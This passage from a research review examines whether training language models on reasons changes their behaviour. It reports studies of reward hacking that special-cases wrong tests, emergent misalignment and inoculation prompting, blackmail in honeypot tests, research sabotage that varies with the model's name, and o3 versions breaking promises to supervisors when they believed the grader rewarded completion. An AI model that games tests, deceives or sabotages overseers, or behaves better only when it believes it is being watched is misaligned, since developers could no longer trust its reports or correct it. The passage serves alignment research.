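The box example suggests why so few examples could cause such a large change. The other 8,028 demonstrations carried no information about which motive was right, so only the 164 could settle it. A developer who relies on explanations therefore has to worry about rare examples that contradict them. Preference data is likely to contain some, such as a response that annotators chose because it flattered the user.

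The models also learned rules from the documents less well than they learned motives. The demonstrations required only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the documents raised correct use of the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without working through any cases, so part of it came from the worked examples rather than the explanation.

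Google DeepMind's interpretability team had better results with a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote documents and demonstrations about a set of desirable traits, then ran four safety tests that differed from the training conversations. Demonstrations helped on all four, and documents helped on most. But the team spent weeks getting documents to work at all, and some early versions severely damaged the model's other abilities.

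### Correct answers with bad reasoning

If good reasons improve behaviour, bad reasons might make it worse even when every action in the training data is correct. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tests this with GPT-4o-mini on simple programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing code that treated that test's input as a special case. This is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored.

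The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it special-cased 28% of the time. They generated ten attempts at each problem, discarded every hack and checked the remaining solutions, many of them by hand. This left 146 honest solutions. They then removed the instruction and trained the model on the honest solutions along with the reasoning that preceded them.

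Hacking became more common on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on the honest solutions but kept the instruction, hacking became less common.

The reasoning is the likely cause. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, and 32% contained a stated intention to pass them. In one example, the task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 from the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning discussed building "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" before settling on the correct code. This response passes a check on outcomes, but training on it also teaches the model to reason about workarounds.

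Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text written by a copy of itself. This works mainly between copies of the same model, so the researchers trained other models on the same 146 solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before training. But every model hacked more than it did when trained with the instruction left in the prompt, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

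A further test would be to train on the code alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the cause would have to be in the correct code. The researchers agreed in the comments on their post that this test would be valuable, but they had not run it. They also don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models hack.

### Giving the model an excuse

The opposite approach is to put the explanation in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on other topics too. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

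Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers unsurprising, so the model has little to learn from them. The instruction does not explain the capitals, so training changes the model's general habits only in its use of capitals.

The method also works on a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which models that learn to write insecure code sometimes become malicious on unrelated topics. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this. A milder instruction saying that the assistant's code often has a subtle error also worked. A placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not, so the benefit came from the instruction's content, not the extra text.

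Another experiment tested whether the model has to understand the training prompt for inoculation to work. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when its name was Alice and in Spanish when its name was Bob. A training prompt that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on the same idea, found in four settings that models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and almost as much of the wanted skill. Instructions worked better when they brought out the behaviour more strongly before training. This limits the method, because a model may refuse such instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the instructions often failed to produce the harmful behaviour they described.

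Inoculation might help when annotators have rewarded something unwanted. If they favoured flattering responses, for example, a developer could train on those responses with an instruction to flatter the user, then leave the instruction out when the assistant is in use. Unlike collecting new labels, this would cost almost nothing, but the developer would have to know about the flattery first.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found a serious weakness in inoculation. They confirmed that inoculated models behave well on the usual tests, but the models misbehaved again when the prompt resembled the instruction from training. Harmless instructions of a similar form, and even instructions with the opposite meaning, could also trigger the misbehaviour. The problem was smaller but still present when the model had written its own training responses or when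 the responses included reasoning.

An older result has the same weakness. Models trained on insecure code had seemed safe if the users in the training data asked for the code for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way became misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds that prompts revive the behaviour most strongly when they put the model into an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced.

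Inoculation seems to tie the unwanted behaviour to a kind of prompt instead of preventing the model from learning it. If the model had fully learned the meaning of the instruction that excused the behaviour, an instruction with the opposite meaning would not trigger it. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, as Dubiński and colleagues note.

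### Other explanations for better behaviour

A model that behaves better after learning reasons may not be acting for those reasons. Explanations also make the training text longer, more detailed and often more varied, and they give the model something to recite, any of which could account for the improvement.

Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many smaller rules and was as long as the second. Both the explanations and the smaller rules reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules, so explanations may help partly because they are more specific. The explanations did more than the smaller rules to prevent one error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5 made this error in 20% of cases with the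 bare rules, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with the explanations.

The effect could also come from the documents' topic. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy learned from 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the right action, and another learned from the same number in which AIs chose the wrong one. Both sets included the AIs' reasons. The copies then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training. On most chat tests, the two copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a copy that had seen neither set. All three did about the same on tests where the model worked as an agent.

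If documents about misbehaving AIs help as much as documents about good ones, the good AIs' reasons can't explain the benefit. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. The result doesn't refute Anthropic's experiments, which used different documents and followed them with harmlessness training. But it shows why documents that teach good reasons need to be compared with documents that cover the same topic and teach something else. The cheese experiment includes this comparison, but the main results of Kutasov and colleagues do not.

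More varied training data can also help, even when it gives no reasons for good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues took a set of harmful requests for reinforcement learning and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the assistant could use, though the tools were never useful for the task. Training on these requests reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots faster than training on the plain ones.

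The documents could also teach a model to recite reasons that don't guide what it does. Baines and colleagues' model, which praised the charter and then chose the cheapest crew, apparently learned to do this. In another of their experiments, a model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Google DeepMind's early models could name the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

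Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the models were merely reciting the constitution and found some evidence that they were not. The models that remembered the constitution best also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. However, the models differed in how much they had trained on the constitution, and more training could improve memory and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully adopted Claude's values as their own.

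A reader's comment on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* argues that training on good written reasons may not strengthen the process that produced them, because training makes text more likely through whatever change to the model is easiest. A reward model can write a sound assessment but reach its verdict some other way, and an assistant could similarly write good ethical reasons but base its actions on something else.

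### A test for acting on a reason

If a model acts for a reason, its behaviour should change once it believes the reason no longer applies. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test whether models do what their developers want or whatever they believe earns a high score. The two usually coincide in ordinary training.

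Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on documents saying that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

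| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The comparison shows that the honesty of the late version with 9% depended on its beliefs about what the grader wanted. Without the comparison, that version would look like the more honest model. The researchers put the beliefs into documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may infer that it is being tested and choose the answer that looks best.

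The same approach could test whether a model has learned good reasons for its behaviour. Suppose an assistant learns to decline when a manager asks for an employee's medical details. In every demonstration, the employee has not consented and company policy forbids sharing. We can then find out what the assistant has learned by testing it on all four combinations: with and without consent, and with and without a policy against sharing.

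| Employee has consented | Policy | Acts on consent | Acts on policy | Has only learned to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Forbids sharing | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Yes | Forbids sharing | Shares | Declines | Declines |
| No | Allows sharing | Declines | Shares | Declines |
| Yes | Allows sharing | Shares | Shares | Declines |

Only the first row appears in training. An assistant that declines when either objection applies would share only in the last row, which is arguably the best behaviour.

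To find out whether the explanation made the difference, researchers could train four copies on the same requests and the same refusals:

- one with no explanation
- one with explanations about consent
- one with explanations about policy
- one with explanations that are just as long, careful and varied but don't bear on the decision, for example about how the company stores its records.

If the last copy behaves as well on new cases as the two with relevant explanations, richer text is enough to account for the improvement. Variety in the situations can't explain any difference, because all four copies learn from the same situations. If the second and third copies each match their own column of the table, the content of the reasons has changed what they learned. If the second copy mentions consent in every case but declines whether or not the employee has consented, it has learned to repeat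 the reason without applying it.

None of the experiments at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind combines all of these controls. The cheese and charter experiments come closest because they vary the reason and keep the demonstrations fixed. Neither includes irrelevant explanations, although the charter experiment has a control with unrelated documents.

Højmark and colleagues' method could then check for a motive the table leaves out. Two more copies of the consent-trained assistant would each learn from a different set of documents, one saying that graders reward sharing and the other that they reward declining. If the assistant really acts on consent, both copies should treat each of the four cases the same way.

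A model that passes a test in one context may fail it in another. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip. Tests of the four cases should therefore include both unfamiliar settings and prompts that resemble the training data.

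Changing the assistant's name would also be a useful test. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. A good reason not to sabotage research applies whatever the AI is called, so a model that acts on that reason should behave equally well under any name.
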